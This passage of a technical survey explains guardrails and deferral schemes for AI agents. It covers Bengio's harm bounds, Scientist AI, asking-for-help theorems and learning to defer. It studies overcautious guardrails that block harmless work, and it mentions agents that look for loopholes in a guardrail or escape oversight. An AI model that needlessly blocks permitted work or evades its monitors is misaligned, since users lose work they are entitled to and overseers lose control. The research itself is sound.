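A filter that used the average would allow the deletion, since 0.006 is below 0.02. Chow's rule also uses the average. If the posteriors are right, blocking every action that a theory with 1% probability rates as too risky mostly blocks harmless work.

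The veto makes more sense when many actions depend on the same theory. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 such deletions on one morning, before anyone sees the results. On average, six would do harm, but there is a 90% chance that almost none do, a 9% chance that about ten do, and a 1% chance that about 500 do. If 500 failures at once would be much worse for the company than 500 spread over several years, it has a reason beyond the expected number of failures to block the deletions.

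### What the guarantee promises

Proposition 3.3 in the paper covers data drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and it has no α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm as the bound. In the example, the products are 0.00009, 0.0009 and 0.005, so the bound is the live-service theory's 0.5 and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

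The proposition guarantees that, after enough data, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound. The true theory then has the highest posterior, so any theory with a larger product of posterior and predicted harm must predict more harm than the true theory does. Its estimate is therefore a safe upper limit. The proposition does not establish how much data is enough. An agent's data are also not independent draws, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

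Proposition 4.5 drops the requirement of independence. Let δ be the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is at or below the cautious bound for every action and at every step. The guarantee survives a change of tools or tasks, as long as the true theory covers the new conditions too.

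Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold. If the chance were higher, an investor could profit on average from a share whose price moved the same way, by buying at the start and selling after such a rise. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior. While it stays above that level, the true theory passes the plausibility test, and the worst plausible theory is at least as pessimistic as the truth.

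The confidence a designer requires can change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the three theories about the branches had priors of 1/3 each. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0167. If the designer chooses 0.016, the live-service theory is excluded and the guardrail allows the deletion. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which keeps the live-service theory under consideration, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

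### How low α has to be

The condition on α is easy to meet with three theories, but with a realistic number, the true theory has a tiny prior. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the guarantee needs α below 0.00000001. The guardrail can then block an action because of any theory with a posterior of at least one in 100 million. Up to 100 million theories can meet this threshold, and the guardrail has to find the one that predicts the most harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

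The prior may be even lower than one in a million. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which develops the same approach further, proposes a prior that halves with every additional bit needed to write a theory down. A 20-bit theory then has a prior of about one in a million. A 1,000-bit theory, the length of a sentence or two of plain text, has a prior of about 10^−301, so with δ = 0.01, α would have to be below about 10^−303.

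The data usually raise the true theory's probability well above its prior, so a larger α will often work in practice. But Bengio and colleagues constructed a case in which a larger α would fail. The true theory gives a particular first observation a 1% chance, a rival theory predicts it with certainty, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If the observation occurs, the true theory's probability falls to about a hundredth of its small prior, and no later data can restore it.

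A low α also helps when harm can go unrecorded. One theory might define harm as a broken service, and another as an error log that shows a broken service. While the log is accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, so a guardrail with a low enough α keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to delete the log.

### The exploding bandit

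Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit, a row of ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has a list of ten digits, each zero or one, that the agent can see. A second list, shared by all the arms, is hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each reward. It favors arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

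The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. An explosion counts as a death and ends the episode. The episode also ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms, or after 25 steps.

Bengio and colleagues deliberately made reward conflict with safety, and they compare this to a user whose profits conflict with safety. An arm explodes 50% of the time if its average reward equals the limit, 16% of the time if it is one point below, and 2% of the time if it is two points below. Lowering the harm threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore reduces the highest average reward a perfectly informed guardrail can permit by about one point.

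They compared four guardrails at several harm thresholds, over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Theory with the largest product | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
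| Proposition 4.5 | Worst plausible theory | Depends strongly on α |

The many deaths under the cheating guardrail at a threshold of 0.1 are unsurprising, because if every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of 25-step episodes would end in one.

With α close to 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and the agent often died. The agent also earned more reward, until at a threshold of 0.1 early deaths became so common that the reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Raising the threshold hardly helped, because the cautious bound overestimated the danger of most arms.

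At middling values of α, the worst-case guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one. It sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes fewer deaths and more reward, so it showed no consistent advantage over simple averaging. The game favors averaging, however, because the simulation draws the hidden list from the agent's own starting prior, and the computer can calculate every posterior exactly. The experiment did not test a guardrail with a badly wrong prior, which may occur in a novel situation.

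Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious bound was high enough, using an agent that chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or deaths. Since the true list has a prior of 1/1,024, the theory guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 1,024 × α. That is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but the theory guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory guaranteed.

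But this success rate came mostly from the less dangerous arms. For arms that would explode half the time, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. A designer who chose α by the overall success rate could therefore get a guardrail that fails to block the most dangerous actions.

### The agent's missing evidence

The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. They note that some simple theories may predict harm from a harmless action and still fit any amount of data. For instance, a theory that branch deletions are safe until Friday and disastrous afterwards fits every record made before Friday. Suppose this theory takes 20 more bits to write down than the theory that deletions are always safe. Under the prior that halves with every bit, the Friday theory is about a millionth as probable.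 That is too improbable to affect a guardrail with an α of 0.005, but a guardrail with an α of 0.00000001 would block every deletion planned for after Friday, however many earlier ones had gone well.

Experience can rule out other alarming theories, but the guardrail may prevent the agent from gaining that experience. In the example with three theories, two harmless deletions would exclude the live-service theory at an α of 0.005, while an α of 0.00000001 would require 20. If the theory predicted harm 3% of the time instead of 50%, excluding it at that same smaller α would take about 460 harmless deletions, because a harmless result is only weak evidence against a small risk. At a threshold of 0.02, the theory would still block the deletion, so the agent could never collect those 460 results itself.

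Bengio and colleagues suggest, as a plausible approach, that a mentor could supply the missing evidence by demonstrating harmless behavior, but they do not prove a limit on overcaution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves that a related pessimistic agent can perform nearly as well as its best mentor while turning to mentors for exploration less and less often.

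### Scientist AI as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true without pursuing goals. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would identify the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. It could also refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people.

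The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. A company would therefore have to run a second powerful system alongside the first. The guardrail may also reject requests whose premises are very improbable, because estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. Such rejections would affect unusual work most, including harmless work in novel situations.

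LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing the system. In 2026 its researchers published a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe under stated assumptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger from the guardrail. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among those with similar accuracy, and that training gives the predictor no reward for the consequences of its answers. They bound the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by

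largest dangerous share at any accuracy level before training × the most that training can multiply such a share

Neither factor can be calculated directly in practice, so the bound does not yet give a number.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim concerns the predictor's honesty. Even with an accurate predictor, a stricter threshold blocks more harmless work, and the safety case gives no estimate of how much useful work the guardrail would stop.

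Its guardrail also differs from the one in the bandit experiment because it uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, so an improbable theory that predicts harm counts only in proportion to its probability. The guardrail withholds an answer if the odds of harm from releasing it are at least a set multiple of the odds from withholding it.

Suppose that factor is two. The guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised it from 30% to 40%. Designers can avoid the first result by having the guardrail treat all probabilities below some floor as equal. A floor of one in 100,000 would let the first answer through. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on the floor as well as the factor.

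The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe choice. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a safe default action. An agent that has cancelled a flight but not yet booked the replacement has no such default. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a total risk budget for all releases, but leave the details to future work.

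### Objections and replies

The guarantee of Proposition 4.5 requires the true theory to be on the guardrail's list, and critics can fairly doubt that any list contains a correct theory of the whole world. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, but it may never settle on just one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. A theory can also predict everyday data well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

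According to the safety case, its theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This makes it more likely that the list includes the truth. But a longer list also spreads the prior more thinly, so a guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 would need a lower α and would block more harmless actions. The averaging guardrail in the safety case avoids this problem, but Proposition 4.5 does not apply to it.

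Approximation error is another difficulty. A computer can calculate exact posteriors for 1,024 hidden lists but not for all theories of the world, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these estimates can approach the true posteriors with more computing power, without unlimited data. Until they do, the safety case recommends using a safety margin as large as the possible error and abstaining when the error is large.

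Such a margin can leave little or no room under a strict threshold. If the threshold is 0.0012 and the estimate may be off by 0.001, the guardrail can allow only actions that it scores below 0.0002. If the estimate may be off by 0.0012, it cannot safely allow anything. Even if the accuracy argument holds, the predictor may also be confidently wrong on rare questions. An agent that searches for loopholes might find those questions, and Bengio and colleagues list this danger among the open problems in the 2025 paper.

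The safety case also leaves the designers to define harm. According to the safety case, a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but the designers' definition need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and is never the predictor's goal. The predictor can also account for several interpretations of a rule written in ordinary language.

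How broadly harm is defined strongly affects usefulness. One of the safety case's examples of harm is an AI system that escapes human oversight. A guardrail that blocked only this would interrupt little office work, but it would also let an agent delete a colleague's code branches. A rule against "disclosing confidential information" covers more everyday harm, but it is so vague that, on one reading, even telling a supplier a delivery date breaks it. A guardrail that blocks every action that violates any plausible reading will stop many ordinary emails. Weighting each reading by its probability will stop fewer, but it may let through an email that the sender's employer considers a leak.

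Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about Scientist AI, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that the new design does not have to cost more than current ones and that developers could build it step by step. The 2025 proposal includes a short-term version that adapts existing language models to estimate risk. It could be ready sooner but would lack the stronger guarantees expected of a system trained from scratch.

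## When an agent can learn to ask for help less often

A mentor can give an agent evidence that would be too dangerous for it to gather itself. But if the agent always needs the mentor, a person ends up doing much of the work. Several theorems establish when an agent can stay safe while asking for help less and less often.

### Learning without ever guessing

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied a learner that must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. An adversary may choose the questions, so new questions need not resemble old ones. The aim is to limit how often the learner says "I don't know".

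One of their examples is a bar with a group of regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there without a second regular, the peacemaker. The owner doesn't know who either of them is and wants to predict from the group present whether a fight will break out. With 20 regulars, more than a million groups are possible, so memorizing the outcome for each could take over a million nights. But there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that uses El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, answering only when every pair not yet ruled out leads to the same prediction, will say "I don't know" at most 379 times, because the outcome rules out at least one pair each time.

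Learning takes longer when the outcome is partly random. By Li and colleagues' formula, a learner has to output "I don't know" about 18,400 times to estimate, within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, the chance that one kind of action does harm.

Forbidding wrong answers can also force a learner to abstain very often. Suppose a deletion is harmless only if every condition on an unknown list holds, with the list drawn from 40 candidates such as "a backup exists". A learner that must never answer wrongly may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times (2^20). A learner that guesses "harmful" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them false refusals. A filter could therefore use the second method safely, as long as someone points out each false refusal.

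Both methods need the true rule to be among those the learner considers. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) called this requirement a major limitation and studied a version that relaxes it.

### Catastrophe as a product of small risks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow the agent to make mistakes but try to keep each one cheap. At every step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Over T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is

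payoff at step 1 × payoff at step 2 × … × payoff at step T

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Each overall chance is the product of the chances at each time step. If the mentor's is 99% and the agent's is 95%, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the rate at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of time steps, T, grows.

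Most theories of learning require only that the average loss per step approach zero. That requirement is too weak here because small risks add up over a long task.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer more than once, it relies on an assumption called local generalization: an action that the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, for some constant L,

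difference in payoff between the mentor's action here and the mentor's action there ≤ L × distance between the two situations

where both payoffs are for acting in the present situation.

### Why asking too rarely can be fatal

Even with local generalization, an agent cannot always reduce its rate of asking to zero and stay safe. By Theorem 4.1 in the paper, for any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero as T grows, there are tasks on which the regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

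In the proof, each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into equal sections. The agent has two possible actions. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one section.

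Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. The wrong action then carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Together, these leave it only about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

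The result depends on the number of sections. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and never guess. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the total chance of catastrophe would be only about 12%. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

An accounting agent with 10,000 clients would face a similar problem if each client had unwritten preferences that revealed nothing about the other clients' preferences. If most clients followed the same rules, the agent could learn those rules from a few clients.

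### An algorithm that needs less and less help

Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class. The VC dimension is one measure of learnability. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Policies of the form "archive every file older than x days" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them archives a newer file while keeping an older one. In the proof of Theorem 4.1, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections, since each section can have its own safe action.

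A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Make a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and give each candidate the same weight.
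2. On a random share of steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. On the other steps, pick a candidate at random in proportion to its weight and look at the action it proposes.
4. Search the stored situations in which the mentor took that same action. If none is close enough to the present one, ask the mentor and store the answer.
5. If one is close enough, take the proposed action.

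The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. When the agent does depart, the distance check limits the damage, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation.

Suppose one number is enough to describe a situation, L is 1, and the agent takes a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof allows about 100 departures from the mentor's policy, each adding at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total added risk of at most 1%. The agent asks at random on 10% of steps, and asks about unfamiliar situations on at most another 1%.

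The result is much weaker when a situation takes more numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the rate of asking in Theorem 5.2 falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), and the bound on regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Bound on rate of asking after a million steps | Bound on added chance of catastrophe | Steps until the bound on asking falls to 10% |
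|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1 million |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 10^42 |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10^402 |

This happens because the number of small regions grows exponentially with n. Ten regions cover a line if each is a tenth of its length, but covering a ten-dimensional space at the same resolution takes 10 billion. An agent that handles email and code would probably need far more than ten numbers to describe its situation.

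These figures are upper bounds on how often an agent needs to ask in the worst case, and an agent with repetitive work might need to ask much less. With the settings used in the proof, the algorithm asks at random on 72% of steps when n is 10, however familiar the work is. A designer who knew the work well could choose a lower rate. But the omitted constants and logarithms could push some of the bounds above 100%, in which case the theorem would give no meaningful limit on asking after a million steps.

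### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent also has to get its work done, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to such tasks, including ones where a single action can make success permanently impossible.

Regret here is the difference in value between two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. Some earlier theories compared the two only from the agent's current position. By that standard, an agent that had cancelled a flight it couldn't rebook would count as successful if it then did as well as anyone could without a flight. Under the new measure, the agent's regret includes the whole value of the trip.

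The proof treats drifting away from the mentor's likely path as the catastrophe to avoid. If the agent's total chance of drifting is small, it mostly faces the situations the mentor would have faced and earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The average reward lost per step and the rate of asking for help therefore approach zero.

The bound on the rate of asking after T steps now falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). After a million steps, this bound and the bound on the average loss of reward are both 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over time is tiny when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could significantly reduce how often it asks, because it would no longer have to learn about every region by asking.

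The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. If the agent wrongly treats a new situation as familiar, it may act where the mentor's past answers don't apply, and the limit on damage no longer holds.

Critics could also object that similar situations don't always call for similar actions. Deleting the branch "release-1" may be harmless, while deleting "release-2" shuts down a service. Plaut and colleagues reply with an example from medicine. If the risk of cancer rose sharply once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, a good description of the situation would put a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent doesn't need the description itself if its distance measure reflects it. For the branches, a good description would include which services depend on each one.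 But such details can increase n, and therefore how much asking the theorem allows.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of similarity to decide when to defer to its mentor. Like Bengio's guardrail, the agent assigns probabilities to theories of the world. It selects theories from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward under these theories. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to do much better than this plan, and it always defers when the plan's worst-case reward is zero.

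Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. In one of their examples, the agent outperforms a mentor who flips a coin to choose between two actions, even though one gives twice as much reward. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety theorem shows that, for any event simple enough to compute, an agent with a high enough β will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor may.

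One of the agent's theories matches the truth exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Like the theory that deletions become disastrous after Friday, it fits all the evidence so far, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it. Any plan that causes the event at the next step has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent picks another plan or, if every plan has that worst case, asks the mentor.

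The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / prior probability of the theory that predicts disaster

If that prior is one in a billion and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999999999. The agent must then take extremely improbable theories seriously. Bengio's worst-case guardrail is so cautious for the same reason.

The theorem covers harmless events as well as harmful ones. The reasoning that stops the agent from causing the first data leak also stops it from sending the first email to a new supplier. If the mentor sends that email and ordinary rewards follow, this refutes the theory that it would bring disaster, and the agent no longer has that reason to avoid such emails. But someone has to demonstrate each new kind of event, or the agent has to do without it, and in an unfamiliar setting many useful actions have never happened before.

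Cohen and Hutter's agent also asks for help less and less, but these results are consistent with Theorem 4.1 because the settings differ. Cohen and Hutter fix one environment, give its true theory a positive prior, and let time run without limit. Plaut and colleagues choose the worst task for each length of time, so a longer task can have more sections to learn about. Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long their agent takes to become self-sufficient, and a computer could run it only with very simple sets of theories.

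### Abstaining on arbitrary new cases

A filter can also abstain on unfamiliar cases without consulting anyone. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for a classifier that faces arbitrary new cases. The classifier learns from labelled training cases and is also given an unlabelled batch of the new cases.

The method needs a batch of new cases because an attacker who finds a single error can keep repeating it, and the copies look suspicious only as a group. The method first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for an alternative that agrees with the classifier on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. Since the training data can't show which of the two is right, the method abstains wherever they disagree. It repeats the search until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share of the new cases.

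With n training cases, n new cases and a class of rules with VC dimension d, let

ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier makes errors on at most 2ε of the new cases and abstains on at most ε of cases like the training ones. If d is 10, n is a million and δ is 5%, those limits are 6.8% and 3.4%. Lowering the error limit to 0.12%, the threshold from the earlier deletion example, would take about 5 billion training cases with the same d and δ. The designer can also reduce errors by accepting more abstention on cases like the training ones.

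A classifier can abstain much less often if it is allowed a few errors. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example of points on two arcs, a classifier that must never err abstains on practically everything, even when the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues' classifier, which is allowed a few errors, answers nearly all new cases from the same source once it has enough data.

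No theorem can limit abstention on the new cases in the same way, because they may have nothing in common with the training data. The bound is

abstention on new cases ≤ abstention on familiar cases + statistical distance between the two

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. If 10% of an agent's work is of a completely new kind and the rest is familiar, the filter in the example abstains on at most 13.4% of the work. If all of it is new, the filter may block everything.

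Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, count the total loss instead, with 1 for an error and a fixed cost c for abstaining. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain so that the worst of these rules would cause the smallest loss. Its expected loss is at most

c × statistical distance + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

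With c = 0.1, 10% of cases of a new kind, and the same d and n as before, the loss is at most about 0.0104. The filter would lose 0.01 of this even if it abstained on exactly the new cases, so not knowing in advance which cases are new adds at most about 0.0004. But c, the penalty for each abstention, can be large for an agent, for example when it abstains after cancelling a flight.

These guarantees are hard to apply to an agent that acts on one situation at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector daily and flagging cases afterwards. This can help with a harmful image that is still online, but not with an email that has already been sent. A filter could use last week's actions as its unlabelled batch, but the guarantee would then cover only further actions from the same source.

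The rule that separates harmful from harmless cases also has to stay the same. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that learning always requires some relationship between the training labels and the test labels. If a company makes its suppliers' prices confidential on Monday, emails labeled harmless the previous Friday may now have the wrong label.

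Some users will also face more abstentions than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method when the training data underrepresent a group of people, because rejecting some groups more often than others can itself be harmful.

A low error rate still allows many errors over a million cases. Plaut and colleagues instead limit the total risk, but their method requires a mentor.

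### Whether a safe mentor exists

The theorems on asking for help compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as reassuring as the mentor is safe. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps, a mentor must have an average risk of about one in 100 million per step. By the rule of three, confirming this from the mentor's record alone would take about 300 million harm-free decisions. A mentor with a risk of one in 100,000 per step would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a million steps, and an agent that did no worse would have zero regret.

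The agent asks for help most in unfamiliar situations, so it matters whether the mentor knows them any better. An agent that meets a company's old payroll system for the first time can ask a clerk who has used it for years. Other situations are new to everyone. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss the signs of COVID-19. When the disease first appeared, an agent could have recognized that the scans were unusual, but radiologists had no experience of the disease either and could not have told the agent what the scans meant.

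A mentor can be safe without being skilled. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of situations. In a 2026 result, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with the best of its mentors, so one good mentor may be enough. But in a new field, a cautious person may stay safe by refusing to do anything. An agent that learned from this mentor would also do nothing, which would make it useless. It would still satisfy Plaut and colleagues' guarantees, because the mentor earns no reward either.

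The theorems also assume that the mentor chooses the action. A user who approves commands in a coding agent such as Codex instead judges actions that the agent has chosen, which can be harder. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have stumbled on it. For example, an engineer who would never delete a live database may still approve a long script that deletes it. A proof about agents that copy a mentor's actions therefore doesn't establish that approval by the same mentor is safe.

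Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. They also propose studying agents that learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. This could reduce the need for a mentor where small harms give warning of large ones, but it would not help if the first mistake were irreparable.

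## Deferring to human reviewers who have limited time

The theorems on asking for help assume a mentor who answers at once and is almost never wrong. Real reviewers make mistakes, and each can judge only a limited number of cases an hour. A system that defers to them therefore has to estimate which cases they would judge better than it would, and whether the improvement is worth the delay.

### Counting the human's errors

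Under plain abstention, a system holds back whenever its own chance of error exceeds a fixed limit. Learning to defer replaces that limit with the expected error of the human who would take over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a system to minimize this quantity, added up over all cases:

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (human's loss + cost of asking)

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides for itself. Madras and colleagues proved that if the human's loss is the same in every case, the objective reduces to that of plain abstention, which is therefore the right rule only when the human handles all cases equally well.

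Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied the version in which every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, whoever makes it. The objective is then the error rate of the human and the model together, plus any cost of asking. To minimize it, the system should defer when

model's chance of error ≥ human's chance of error on this case + cost of asking

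Suppose a filter has to assess two actions, and asking a person is as undesirable as a 2% chance of error. The first action changes an obscure database that the reviewer has never worked on. The second pays a supplier the reviewer knows well.

| Action | Filter's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Plain abstention with a 10% limit | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database change | 20% | 35% | Defer | Keep (20% is below 37%) |
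| Supplier payment | 8% | 1% | Keep | Defer (8% is above 3%) |

Each rule sends the reviewer one of the two actions, so both take the same amount of human time. But over 100 such pairs, plain abstention leads to 43 errors on average, while learning to defer leads to 21.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that may have low confidence in diagnosing melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should make the diagnosis. They also point out that if the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often for that group.

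A safety filter that keeps a hard case instead of deferring it to a human can still block the action. It probably should block the database change if a mistake would be irreversible, because neither a 20% nor a 35% chance of error is acceptable. The rule compares only two decision-makers and doesn't include the option of dropping the task.

Mozannar and Sontag train a single network for both jobs by treating deferral as one more possible answer. The network learns to raise the score of the correct answer in every training case, and also the score of deferral in cases the human got right. This requires a record of the human's decisions alongside the correct ones. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to learn a reviewer's strengths from as few as 20 labelled images. But their reviewers were simulated, and each was always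 right about some kinds of image and always wrong about the others. In a novel situation there may be no record, so the system has to guess the human's error rate as well as its own.

### How many people the reviews take

If 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour and defer 1% of them, reviewers receive 600 cases an hour. At two minutes per case, this keeps 20 reviewers fully occupied.

Even 20 people would fall behind, because cases arrive unevenly. Take a single reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision, in hours, is

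1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

When 24 cases arrive per hour, each takes 10 minutes on average, including the wait for review. At 28.5 cases per hour, the average rises to 40 minutes, although the review itself still takes about two. A reviewer cannot save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one, so clusters of cases that arrive by chance take longer to clear when there is less spare time.

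A large team that shares one queue decides cases much sooner than a single reviewer who is equally busy. By the corresponding formula for several reviewers, 21 people who receive 600 cases an hour and are each busy 95% of the time would decide a case about 3.5 minutes after it arrives, on average, compared with 40 minutes for the single reviewer. This works only if anyone on the team can judge any case. If only one engineer understands the payroll system, payroll cases still wait for that engineer.

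### When many agents meet the same surprise

A company can hire enough reviewers to handle a high average number of deferrals. Unfamiliar events are harder to prepare for, because many agents can encounter the same one at once and all defer to the reviewers.

Suppose a supplier changes its invoice format overnight, and at nine o'clock 300 agents each defer one extra case. The 21 reviewers can handle 630 cases an hour and already receive 600, so they clear the backlog at 30 cases an hour, which takes ten hours. A case that arrives just after nine waits almost half an hour. The 300 cases add less than 0.1% to the month's total of 432,000, so a manager who planned staffing from the monthly average would miss the problem.

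A lasting change is worse. If the agents began to defer 10% of their actions, they would produce 6,000 cases an hour at their normal pace, which would take 200 people to review. If each agent pauses until it gets an answer, the backlog stays limited because paused agents propose nothing new, but the agents can then work only as fast as the reviewers allow. The reviewers make 630 decisions an hour, which is enough for only 6,300 actions instead of 60,000. If unfamiliar cases also take four minutes each instead of two, the agents slow to about a twentieth of their normal speed.

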